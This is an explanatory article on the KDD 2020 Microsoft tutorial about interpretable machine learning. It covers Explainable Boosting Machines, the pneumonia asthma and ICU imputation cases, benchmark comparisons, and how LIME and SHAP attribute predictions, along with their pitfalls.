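# The KDD 2020 tutorial "Intelligible and Explainable Machine Learning: Best Practices and Practical Challenges"

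## What was the tutorial, and how do we know what it taught?

"Intelligible and Explainable Machine Learning: Best Practices and Practical Challenges" was a hands-on tutorial at the August 2020 meeting of KDD, a large annual data mining conference. It was about how people who build predictive models can find out what those models have learned. Rich Caruana, Scott Lundberg, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Harsha Nori and Samuel Jenkins, all then at Microsoft, taught it. They covered two approaches that often compete: training a model that a person can read directly, and training a model too complex to read and then explaining it with a separate method.

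KDD stands for Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining, and the conference series dates from 1989. According to insideHPC's *KDD 2020 Data Mining Conference Goes Virtual Aug 23-27* (2020), the organisers had hoped to hold at least part of the 2020 meeting in person, but the pandemic led them to move it all online. KDnuggets' *KDD-2020 (virtual), the leading conference on Data Science and Knowledge Discovery* (2020) lists 17 hands-on tutorials over the five days, separate from the 31 lecture-style tutorials on the opening Sunday. In many of the hands-on sessions, companies taught their own software. Facebook taught PyTorch, Amazon its cloud services, and NVIDIA its RAPIDS library. The Microsoft session fits that pattern, since each presenter had helped write a widely used tool for understanding models.

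### Accuracy against intelligibility

The presenters' abstract begins with boosting and deep learning, which often predict better than older methods but have made models harder to understand. As a result, developers often had to trade accuracy against intelligibility, Caruana's usual word for how well people can understand what a model has learned. Boosting builds a model out of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier trees. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers.

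A Microsoft project page about the same research lists deep neural networks, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines as the more accurate models in this trade-off, and linear and logistic regression as the more intelligible ones. The two regression methods give each input a fixed weight and add up the results. The trade-off is most harmful in fields such as healthcare, where people need to check, correct and trust a model before they act on its output. People in these fields have often had to use a less accurate model to get one they could understand.

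Suppose a bank uses a table of points to score loan applicants. Everyone starts at 500. A steady income adds 60, heavy debts subtract 40, and a recent missed payment subtracts 90. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 450. An applicant with a steady income, heavy debts and a missed payment scores 430 and gets no loan. Anyone can see why from the table, since the score would have been 520 without the missed payment. A loan officer can also check the table for entries that make no sense and have them changed before the bank turns anyone away because of them. The table is a glass-box model, which means a person can read exactly how each input affects the prediction from the model's form.

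Now suppose the bank replaces the table with a thousand boosted trees because they predict defaults more accurately. The missed payment appears in hundreds of those trees, along with questions about income, debt and length of employment, and its effect on the result depends on the answers to those other questions. The bank has every number in the model but cannot work out by reading them why the applicant was rejected, so the model is called a black box. Even a simple model is a black box if its owner keeps its workings secret, as when a credit agency sells scores to the bank but withholds the formula.

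The bank can still investigate by testing the trees. An analyst might delete the missed payment from the refused application, run it again, and see the predicted chance of repayment rise from 70% to 85%. The analyst then reports that the missed payment weighed heavily. This is a post-hoc explanation, a description of a trained model's behaviour produced afterwards by a separate method. It is useful and needs no access to the inside of the model, but it only describes how the model responded to the applications the analyst tried. The same deletion might barely matter for an applicant with a lower income. The points table doesn't have this limitation, because the table is both the model and the explanation. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two approaches is about how much this limitation matters in practice.

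The division was already familiar by 2020. *Techniques for Interpretable ML* (2020), a review published that January in *Communications of the ACM*, sorted the field into inherently interpretable models and post-hoc methods. It also split the post-hoc methods into global ones, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole, and local ones, which account for a single prediction. For example, an applicant refused a loan wants a local explanation, while a regulator examining the bank's lending policy wants a global one. Practitioners needed advice on choosing a method more than they needed a classification, and the tutorial's presenters offered to teach them how to choose.

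### Who taught it

Caruana was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research with a long interest in medical prediction, and had worked at Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and UCLA's medical school. The glass-box method in the tutorial, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves together. It can also include a limited number of terms for pairs of inputs. EBM grew out of papers that Caruana wrote with Yin Lou, Johannes Gehrke and others. The page *Rich Caruana* in dblp, a standard computer-science bibliography, lists the first at KDD in 2012, a version with pairs of inputs in 2013 and an application to pneumonia patients in 2015. It also lists the 2019 paper in which Nori, Jenkins, Paul Koch and Caruana introduced InterpretML, Microsoft's open-source Python package for glass-box models and post-hoc explanations.

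Lundberg and Ribeiro, by contrast, were known for methods that explain black-box models. Lundberg developed SHAP with Su-In Lee at the University of Washington and published it in 2017. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. Ribeiro presented LIME at KDD in 2016 with Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour around that one case. It was being taught well before the KDD 2020 tutorial. In February 2020, for example, the Data Analytics at Texas A&M Lab (2020) included Ribeiro's code and the 2016 paper in its own tutorial on interpretable machine learning.

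Caruana had argued publicly against black-box models, the kind that LIME and SHAP are meant to explain. The VideoLectures page *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* summarizes a talk Caruana gave at KDD in 2019. Caruana argued that developers who cannot understand what their model has learned are almost certainly shipping one that is less accurate than it could be, and perhaps risky. Caruana also said that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility had disappeared, or nearly so. The talk presented additive models with pairwise terms, the family that includes EBMs, as matching the accuracy of fully complex models while being easier to interpret than logistic regression.

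If that is right for a given problem, a developer has little reason to train a black box and then explain it. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer who has to work with a model somebody else trained, or whose problem a glass-box model handles badly. A session run only by the EBM team could easily have passed over those cases, and one run only by the makers of SHAP and LIME could have skipped whether the black box was needed. The line-up is of interest mainly because both groups taught, so the audience could ask the people best placed to answer either question.

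The rivalry was only between approaches, and all five presenters had the same employer. Caruana had also worked on explaining opaque models for two decades. His papers listed in dblp include one from 1999 on explaining them through similar cases, and others from 2018 and 2019 on auditing and explaining black boxes. InterpretML offers both kinds of method through one interface. The cooperation continued after the conference, and in 2021 Caruana, Lundberg and Nori co-wrote with others a paper urging caution about summaries of which inputs matter most to a model. Still, three of the five presenters came from the InterpretML team, so a listener had some reason to expect the advice to favour glass-box models.

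### What the presenters promised

The plan of the tutorial was older than its line-up of presenters. In 2019 Nori, Jenkins and Caruana offered a session called *Unified tooling for machine learning interpretability* at Strata, a conference for data professionals run by the publisher O'Reilly. Their description opens with the same trade-off and names two ways to reduce it: more accurate interpretable models, and better techniques for explaining black boxes. They promised a framework for thinking about interpretability, help in choosing the right method for real tasks, and case studies. They also announced a new Microsoft toolkit with the first Python implementation of an additive model with pairwise terms, under its earlier name, GA2M. The session was for data scientists and engineers with experience of training and evaluating models.

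The KDD abstract follows this outline closely. The five presenters promised an overview of methods, a framework for choosing among them in real situations, and case studies from healthcare, finance, and work on bias and fairness. They also said they would discuss open problems for researchers and teach participants to use open-source toolkits. The larger change from 2019 was in who was teaching, since Lundberg and Ribeiro could now present SHAP and LIME themselves.

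Nori, Jenkins and Caruana were already offering a framework before Lundberg and Ribeiro, the makers of SHAP and LIME, joined them, so it probably started from the InterpretML team's view of the field. It is unclear how much Lundberg and Ribeiro changed it for KDD. The abstract mentions the framework but doesn't give its rules.

### What survives

The published abstract is a two-page plan written before the event, on pages 3511 to 3512 of the conference proceedings according to dblp. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings, lists another hands-on tutorial in the same volume, *Deep Learning for Search and Recommender Systems in Practice* (2020), as published on 20 August 2020, three days before the conference opened. The abstract is therefore good evidence of what the presenters meant to cover, but weaker evidence of what they did cover or how long they spent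 on each part.

The exact day of the session is uncertain. In one attendee's list of session links, which follows the order of the programme, the tutorial comes between the opening and closing ceremonies. The first two days of the conference were mainly for lecture-style tutorials, workshops and theme days, so the most likely dates are 25 to 27 August.

The recording of the tutorial is about three and a half hours long. No transcript appears to be available, so the written materials are the main evidence for particular points of advice, and they cover some presenters more fully than others.

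The attendee's list gives three links for the session. One is a shortened address whose name combines KDD, SHAP and 2020, which suggests that somebody created it for the session. Another leads to "Explainable AI with Shapley Values", a notebook (a document that mixes text with code the reader can run) in the SHAP code repository. It shows in detail how Lundberg explained the method, with worked examples. However, the link leads to the repository's main line of development, where the maintainers can revise a file at any time, so a passage in a later version of the notebook may not have been there in August 2020.

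The remaining link goes to the InterpretML website, which clearly connects the session to the EBM team's software but is a general home page with no lesson plan for the day. Slides from a few months later are a better guide to the glass-box part. In *Explanation & Interpretability*, a 75-minute class on 8 December, Caruana (2020) taught EBMs and InterpretML and gave explicit advice on when to use black-box explanation, with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots as the examples. (A partial dependence plot graphs a model's average output as one input is set to each of its values in turn.) The class was close to the tutorial in date and subject, so the KDD audience probably heard much of the same material. But it was a different class, which Caruana taught alone, and the title slide credits some twenty collaborators, including Nori and Jenkins but not Lundberg or Ribeiro. Advice known only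 from these slides is best treated as Caruana's own.

Ribeiro's part of the tutorial is the least documented, and none of the three links is specific to it. InterpretML includes a version of LIME, which Ribeiro invented, so participants could have tried the method there, but that doesn't show what Ribeiro chose to present. By August 2020 Ribeiro and co-authors had also published Anchors, which explains a prediction by a rule sufficient to keep that prediction unchanged, and CheckList, a method for systematically testing language software. Either would have suited a session on practical challenges, but the abstract and the links don't establish whether Ribeiro discussed them. There is also no written record of what Ribeiro told the KDD audience about LIME's weaknesses. Ribeiro's papers explain how LIME works and where its developers saw limits, but they are only indirect evidence about the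 tutorial.

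## How does a glass-box model work, and what can it reveal about flawed data?

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) works like the bank's points table but is more flexible. It learns from data how much to add at every value of an input, instead of using a few entries chosen by people.

### From weights to curves

The simplest model in this family is the linear one, with a starting value b0 and a fixed weight for each input:

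score = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + ... + bn·xn

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death or survival, the score is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1-p), where p is the probability of the outcome. The linear model is then logistic regression. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of -2.2 to about 10%. The linear model is limited because each extra year of age has to add the same amount to the score, whether the patient is 30 or 80.

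A generalized additive model (GAM), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the late 1980s, replaces each weight with a learned curve, the shape function:

score = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

In the pneumonia data that Caruana's group studied, the contribution of age to the risk of death is flat until 50, climbs slowly to 66 and steeply to about 90, and then levels off. A single weight for age can't express this shape. Statisticians traditionally fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. In the December 2020 slides, Caruana argued that the statisticians had been too conservative, and that this made their models less accurate and less intelligible.

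A GAM still cannot represent an interaction, an effect of one input that depends on the value of another. Among the pneumonia patients without cancer, risk rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. One curve for age and one for cancer cannot add up to both patterns. The EBM therefore adds terms for some pairs of inputs:

score = b0 + sum of f_i(x_i) + sum of selected f_ij(x_i, x_j)

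A person can read each pair term as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the contribution. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced this form as the GA2M, and the EBM is a faster implementation of it. How much the pairs help depends on the data. In the paper's tests, adding pairs cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% on letter recognition, but only from 28.8% to 28.2% on a physics dataset.

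### How an EBM learns its curves

Training starts with every curve flat at zero. The software fits a shallow decision tree to the current model's errors, using only one input. A tree for age, for example, might test whether age is above 67. The software adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. It may cycle through all the inputs thousands of times. Because the age trees use only age, the software can merge them into one table with a number for each age range.

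Training rotates through the inputs because ordinary boosting, which picks whichever input helps most at each step, can attribute nearly all of the effect to one of two similar inputs. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) explains that taking small steps in strict rotation makes the order of the inputs irrelevant and reduces problems from overlapping inputs. Training takes somewhat longer than with similar methods, but prediction is very fast because it needs only lookups and additions.

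The software then freezes these main effects and computes the residuals, the part of the outcome that the curves don't explain. It searches the residuals for interactions between pairs of inputs. Even 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs, too many to fit one by one or to read, so an algorithm called FAST ranks them. For each pair, FAST cuts each input once, dividing the cases into four boxes. It uses the average residual in each box as the prediction for that box and measures the remaining error. It tries all the possible cuts, keeps the best result for each pair, and ranks the pairs with the least error highest. The user decides how many pairs to include, and the software boosts those in rotation as before.

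FAST is a shortcut that needs plenty of data. Lou and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial cases with 11 true interactions, and it put ten of them at the top of its list in about ten seconds. The most accurate alternative took almost a week. But with 100 inputs and many complicated interactions, FAST needed about a million cases to rank the pairs reasonably well.

### Reading and editing a prediction

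Suppose, using invented numbers, that an EBM predicts the risk of death from pneumonia and has a base score of -2.0, which corresponds to a risk of about 12%. For one elderly patient with asthma, the age curve adds 0.8, the asthma term subtracts 0.4, and the other terms are zero. The total is -1.6, which corresponds to a risk of 1/(1+e^1.6), or about 17%. A doctor can see from the asthma term that the model treats asthma as protective.

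If the doctor thinks that is wrong, the developer can set the asthma term to zero without retraining the model. This patient's score becomes -1.2 and the risk about 23%. The edit raises every asthmatic patient's score by 0.4 and doesn't change the age curve. The effect on risk depends on the patient's original score. For example, a patient whose score rises from 0 to 0.4 goes from a 50% risk to about 60%.

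Developers can also redraw part of a curve, and *GAM Changer (2021)* describes an interactive tool for this. To make terms easy to remove, the fitting procedure shifts each one so that it averages zero over the training data. Deleting a term then leaves the average score unchanged.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The asthma example comes from a real study, which is the first case in Caruana's December 2020 slides. In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

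Another method in the project learned rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who needed that care.

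The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and looked safe for the same reason. The project therefore used logistic regression, in which anyone could find the asthma weight and change it.

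Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a GA2M. They used records of 14,199 patients, each with 46 inputs; 10.86% of the patients had died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the rest. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

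They proposed either deleting the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither change recovers the true risk for asthmatic patients sent home, because the data contain few of them, so the new value has to come from medical judgement. Testing on held-out patients cannot confirm that value, because doctors gave the asthmatic patients in that group the same intensive care.

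Whether the model needs repair also depends on its use. In the keynote talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) said the unedited model would suit a health insurer, whose forecasts should include the effect of treatment. Caruana also advised keeping suspect inputs in the model during training and editing them afterwards. If a developer deletes asthma at the start, related inputs may absorb part of its effect, making the problem harder to see and correct.

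The GA2M was readable and still had the highest AUC, at 0.858, compared with 0.854 for a GAM without pairs, 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it level with the GA2M. These differences are small, so the stronger argument for the GA2M is that people could find the errors in it.

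### How missing values distort the curves

The second case in the slides is MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records that researchers use to predict deaths. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a later paper co-written by Caruana, describes a flaw that an EBM exposed in this dataset. One input is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Low values are dangerous and values near 1,000 are healthy. As expected, the risk learned by the EBM fell as the ratio rose, but it also had a sudden deep dip at about 323.

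The dip comes from how missing data was handled, not from biology. Doctors had not measured the ratio in 60% of patients, mostly because those patients were clearly breathing well. Whoever prepared the data filled in each missing value with the average of the measured ones, 323.6, a common practice. As a result, a large group of healthy patients was recorded with a value that indicates poor lungs. Overall accuracy hardly suffered, because most patients with that recorded value really were healthy. But a patient with a measured ratio of 323 would get a falsely reassuring prediction.

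Editing the curve cannot fix this, because any single value at 323 would be wrong for one of the two groups. A better remedy is to give missing measurements their own code, such as -1, and retrain the model. Two more elaborate methods, which estimate a missing value from the patient's other measurements, also produced ratios well below 1,000 and distorted the curve over a wider range.

The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia data had a similar flaw that editing could fix. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero, meaning it was normal or not recorded, and no patient had a value between 38 and 125. The model filled the empty range by connecting the high risks on either side, so it would have added 0.22 to the score of anyone with a normal pulse. Chen and colleagues reset that range to the level the model had learned for the zeros. They point out that boosted trees or a neural network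 would probably make the same mistake, but nobody could see it by looking at the model.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

In his slides, Caruana calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility "Often Not True!" and cites three papers from 2020, two of which he co-wrote. The InterpretML project published its own comparison around the same time, and the OECD's catalogue of AI tools reproduces it on the page *InterpretML*. The figures are AUCs.

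| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom churn | 0.849 | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Credit fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or beats XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, on all five datasets. But logistic regression comes within 0.003 of the EBM on four of them, so a more complex model had little room to improve. The adult income data are a better test because curves clearly beat fixed weights there, and the EBM and XGBoost tie. An earlier version of the comparison, by Nori and colleagues, left every program on its default settings. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, scored only 0.685 on credit fraud, probably more because of unsuitable settings than a weakness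 of boosted trees.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020), one of the papers in the slides, compared methods on ten datasets. EBMs without pairwise terms averaged an AUC of 86.6%, the same as boosted trees that could use interactions. On MIMIC-II, however, a random forest reached 86.0% and the EBM 83.4%, a gap that could matter in intensive care.

Stronger models have since appeared. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including EBMs, on 51 datasets chosen by hand from more than a thousand. Boosted trees still did well, but the best neural networks equalled or beat them once the researchers had tuned and combined several versions. Tabular foundation models did best on smaller datasets. These are networks trained in advance that can make predictions for a new table without tuning. An EBM that matches XGBoost may therefore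 no longer match the best model available.

Other recent evidence is more favorable to additive models. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and found that the loss from choosing a GAM was modest in many applications, and that GAMs held up especially well on smaller datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built a spline-based GA2M that ranked in the top third of more than 30 models on a benchmark of 300 datasets. When they removed whole regions from the training data for 40 prediction problems and tested the models on those regions, their GA2M lost less accuracy than LightGBM. However, it includes a term for every pair of inputs, so a model with 46 inputs has 1,035 heat maps, more than anyone is likely to read.

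Even a few heat maps can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms of EBMs are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as a GAM without pairs and came close to a full GA2M. Some of the old trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility therefore remains among glass-box models, since a model that is readable in principle can still be too complex to read in practice.

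The claim was never meant to cover every kind of data. In the 2017 keynote, Caruana said that GA2Ms do not work as well as deep networks on raw signals such as pixels and speech, and that they are intelligible only if their inputs are. The brightness of one pixel means little without the pixels around it, so a reader would learn nothing from a curve for it. Much the same is true of single words in a text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)* notes that additive models also lose accuracy on tables in which the outcome depends on many inputs at once. By 2024, the summary of Caruana's talk *The Unexpected Success of GlassBox Learning with Tabular Data* explicitly limited the claim to tabular data.

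### What a readable curve can get wrong

Seeing exactly how a model works does not guarantee that the model describes the world accurately. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. A spline model showed a strong effect of race. A variant of the EBM that boosts the most useful input at each step, instead of rotating through the inputs, showed almost none. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, too close to justify choosing one over the other. Someone auditing the data for racial bias could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used.

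The researchers prefer methods that spread credit over many inputs, because a model that uses few can hide the effect of race inside inputs correlated with it. They also favour trees over splines, since smooth curves cannot show sudden changes such as the dip at the average P/F ratio. They ranked five methods on six properties, and the standard EBM came first, narrowly ahead of a GAM built with XGBoost.

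That result is less decisive than it sounds. Caruana is a co-author, and the ranking gives all six properties equal weight. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from known curves, EBMs recovered the curves less accurately in the worst case than two rival models did. EBMs also learned abrupt jumps in the effect of blood pressure when the true curve was smooth. A jump in an EBM graph is therefore a reason to examine the data, but it may be an artefact of the trees.

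Correlated inputs cause a related problem. If two inputs carry much the same information, the rotation divides the effect between them, and each curve understates their combined effect. Editing one curve then leaves part of the effect in the other. FAST can also pair an input with something that merely correlates with the input it truly interacts with. This happened when Lou and colleagues made one artificial input closely track another, though the false pair's weight shrank quickly as boosting continued. A model can also move part of a main effect's curve into a pair's heat map without changing any prediction. Fitting the main effects first limits this, because the pairs are fitted only to what is left over. But Caruana acknowledged in 2017 that GA2Ms do not solve the problem of correlation.

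A curve also doesn't show cause and effect. The pneumonia model had small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the earlier jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They added that overfitting or the influence of other variables, including unmeasured ones, could produce such details, and that the cause can't be determined from the graph alone. The asthma curve has the same limitation. The researchers could see from it that something was wrong, but they could explain it only because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients.

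## How do LIME and SHAP explain a finished model, and where can they mislead?

LIME and SHAP can explain models that have no curves for a doctor to read, such as a neural network or a thousand boosted trees. They change the inputs, record how the output responds, and use the responses to score each input. The scores depend heavily on how the inputs are changed, which causes many of the methods' known problems.

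### How LIME explains one prediction

The best guide to LIME is the paper that introduced it, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). One of its examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages by whether they are about Christianity or atheism.

To explain why a message got the atheism label, LIME first lists the words in it, because a person can follow a list of words even if the classifier uses something more complicated. It makes several thousand copies of the message with random words deleted and runs each one through the classifier. It then fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs, counting copies that keep most of the original words more heavily. The weights of that model are the explanation. A large positive weight on a word means deleting it makes the atheism label less likely.

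In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = sum over samples z of π(z)·(f(z) - g(z))²

Here f is the black box, and π(z) = exp(-D(x,z)²/σ²) is the weight of a sample z, which shrinks as its distance D from the original case x grows. Ω penalizes complexity, and in the paper's examples it caps the number of words or image patches in the explanation.

The width σ sets how far "close" extends. If risk climbs steeply around the patient's age and is flat elsewhere, a narrow neighbourhood gives age a large weight and a wide one a small weight. In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has specified what this choice is meant to control.

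LIME found a real fault in the newsgroup classifier, which was right on 94% of held-out messages. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many such words was less accurate on held-out messages (88.6%) but more accurate on web pages about the two subjects (69.0% against 57.3%). Most of the people recruited online to compare the two, none of them machine-learning experts, picked the better one from the explanations, whereas choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the worse one.

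For the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled an animal "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

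The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change. The error also suited LIME, which explains an image by greying out patches, because snow fills whole patches. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, since the tone isn't in any particular patch. A linear explanation will also be wrong if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case. LIME can at least measure how well its simple model fits the samples and report that to the user.

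### How SHAP divides a prediction

The weights in a LIME explanation need not add up to the prediction. SHAP values always add up to its difference from the average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing that difference from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to share a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the share of input i is

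φ_i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|!·(n-|S|-1)!/n!]·[v(S and i) - v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is what knowing input i adds. The factorials weight the sets so that φ_i is the average of that addition over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the usual way to treat an input as absent is to fill it in with values from other cases and average the results. If a loan applicant's income is absent, for example, the software runs the model on the application with each of a hundred other applicants' incomes and takes the mean prediction.

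A model with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let f = 2a + 3b + 4ab, where a and b are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For a case with a = b = 1, the averages are:

| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| a = 1 | 5.5 |
| b = 1 | 6.0 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 9.0 |

Input a adds 2.0 if it comes first and 3.0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 2.5. Input b adds 2.5 if it comes first and 3.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 3.0. The two values add up to 5.5, which is the prediction of 9 minus the average prediction of 3.5.

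Without the 4ab term, the SHAP values are 1.0 for a and 1.5 for b, whichever input is added first. These match the values of the model's shape functions, shifted so that each function averages zero. For a, the function is 0 or 2 with an average of 1, so a = 1 contributes 1. With the 4ab term, the interaction contributes 3 more to this prediction than it does on average, and SHAP gives half of that to each input, which raises a's value to 2.5. Someone who sees only the 2.5 can't tell how much of it depends on b, because a = 1 gets 1.5 when b is 0.

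Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties together. The numbers sum to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination (consistency). But the proof holds for a fixed v, and v depends on how absent inputs are filled in. Two analysts who fill them in differently can get different answers, each the unique solution for its own v.

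Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of sample weights. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the original, while these weights are largest for samples with nearly all or nearly none of the inputs present. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, works on any model. They argue that LIME's weights, which are chosen by rule of thumb, can violate local accuracy or consistency.

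The exact SHAP calculation covers every subset of the inputs, and a model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general problem as NP-hard, meaning no fast exact method is known for all cases. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets, while faster methods use the structure of particular models, such as trees. According to InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* page, the version for arbitrary models can be comparatively slow.

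### From linear regression to a language model

The notebook linked from the session introduces SHAP through increasingly complex models. The current version starts with linear regression on California house prices, then moves to an EBM and boosted trees. Next it covers classifying people by income, and it ends with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. But the notebook is labelled a living document, and its state in August 2020 is unknown. An early, unfinished copy uses Boston house prices and lists the sections on boosted trees, logistic regression and deep learning as still to be written.

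Both versions start with the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output at each value of one input. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value for a house is the plot's height at the house's value for that input, minus the average prediction. This equals the input's weight multiplied by the difference between that value and the input's average.

The EBM step combines the tutorial's two approaches by applying SHAP to an EBM. An EBM without pair terms is purely additive, so SHAP recovers the model's own curves, each shifted to average zero. SHAP adds no new information, since anyone could read the curves directly, but the step tests it on a model whose correct explanation is known. In the early copy, this step seems only partly revised. The text proposes boosted trees with a single split each and recommends EBMs as a slower but more accurate alternative, while the code already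 trains an EBM.

Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved the corresponding result for boosted trees. If an input doesn't interact with any other, its SHAP values match its partial dependence plot except for a constant vertical shift. Mayer's example was a model of insurance claims by injured workers that allowed interactions among eight of its ten inputs. The SHAP values for the other two inputs followed their plots exactly, while the values for the eight scattered up and down.

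The notebook's boosted trees produce the same scatter, which is useful because it reveals interactions that a partial dependence plot averages out. In the worked example, a = 1 gets 2.5 or 1.5 depending on b, but the centred plot shows only the average, 2.0. For the language model, the inputs are pieces of text, and SHAP hides some of them and measures how the judgement changes.

### Errors the notebook warns about

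Two of the notebook's warnings already appear in the early copy, so they are the most likely to have reached the KDD audience. One is that the size of a coefficient depends on the units of its input. The early copy's example takes a coefficient of 0.0007 for a home's age in years and wrongly multiplies it by the 525,600 minutes in a year to get 367.92. It should divide, because a minute of age affects the price less than a year does. The current notebook corrects this. The warning still holds, because changing the units greatly changes the coefficient but not the predictions or SHAP values. (In the Boston data, the input is actually the proportion of homes built before 1940, not an age.)

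The early copy also distinguishes between observing an input and setting it. Suppose the model is f = a and b always equals a, so the model does not use b. When a = 1, the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 0.5. If "knowing b" means observing it, then b = 1 implies a = 1, and each input gets an attribution of 0.25. If it means setting b to 1 and leaving a to vary, the average prediction stays at 0.5, so a gets 0.5 and b gets 0.

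The notebook generally recommends setting, because it shows how the model would respond to a change and is easier to compute. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values by observing, but simplified the calculation by assuming independent inputs, which in practice amounts to setting. The choice matters in an audit for discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only setting guarantees zero credit for an input the model ignores. Observing could credit race in a model that never uses it, because race correlates with an input the model does use. But an auditor may want to know about that correlation, and setting would hide it.

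The current notebook adds a warning about scale. A logistic regression is additive in log-odds, so each input's SHAP values lie on a straight line when they are computed in log-odds. They scatter when computed in probabilities, because the same change in log-odds changes different people's probabilities by different amounts, as with the edited asthma term. A developer who compares an EBM's log-odds curves with SHAP values in probabilities will therefore see differences that come only from the scale.

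A standard chart of global importance can also mislead, because it ranks inputs by their mean absolute SHAP value. Suppose one input adds 5 to the score of one person in a thousand, and another moves everybody's score up or down by 0.1. The first has a mean of about 0.01 and ranks far below the second, although it decides the outcome for the few people it affects. Capital gains behave like this in the notebook's income data, and they rank higher when inputs are sorted by the maximum instead of the mean.

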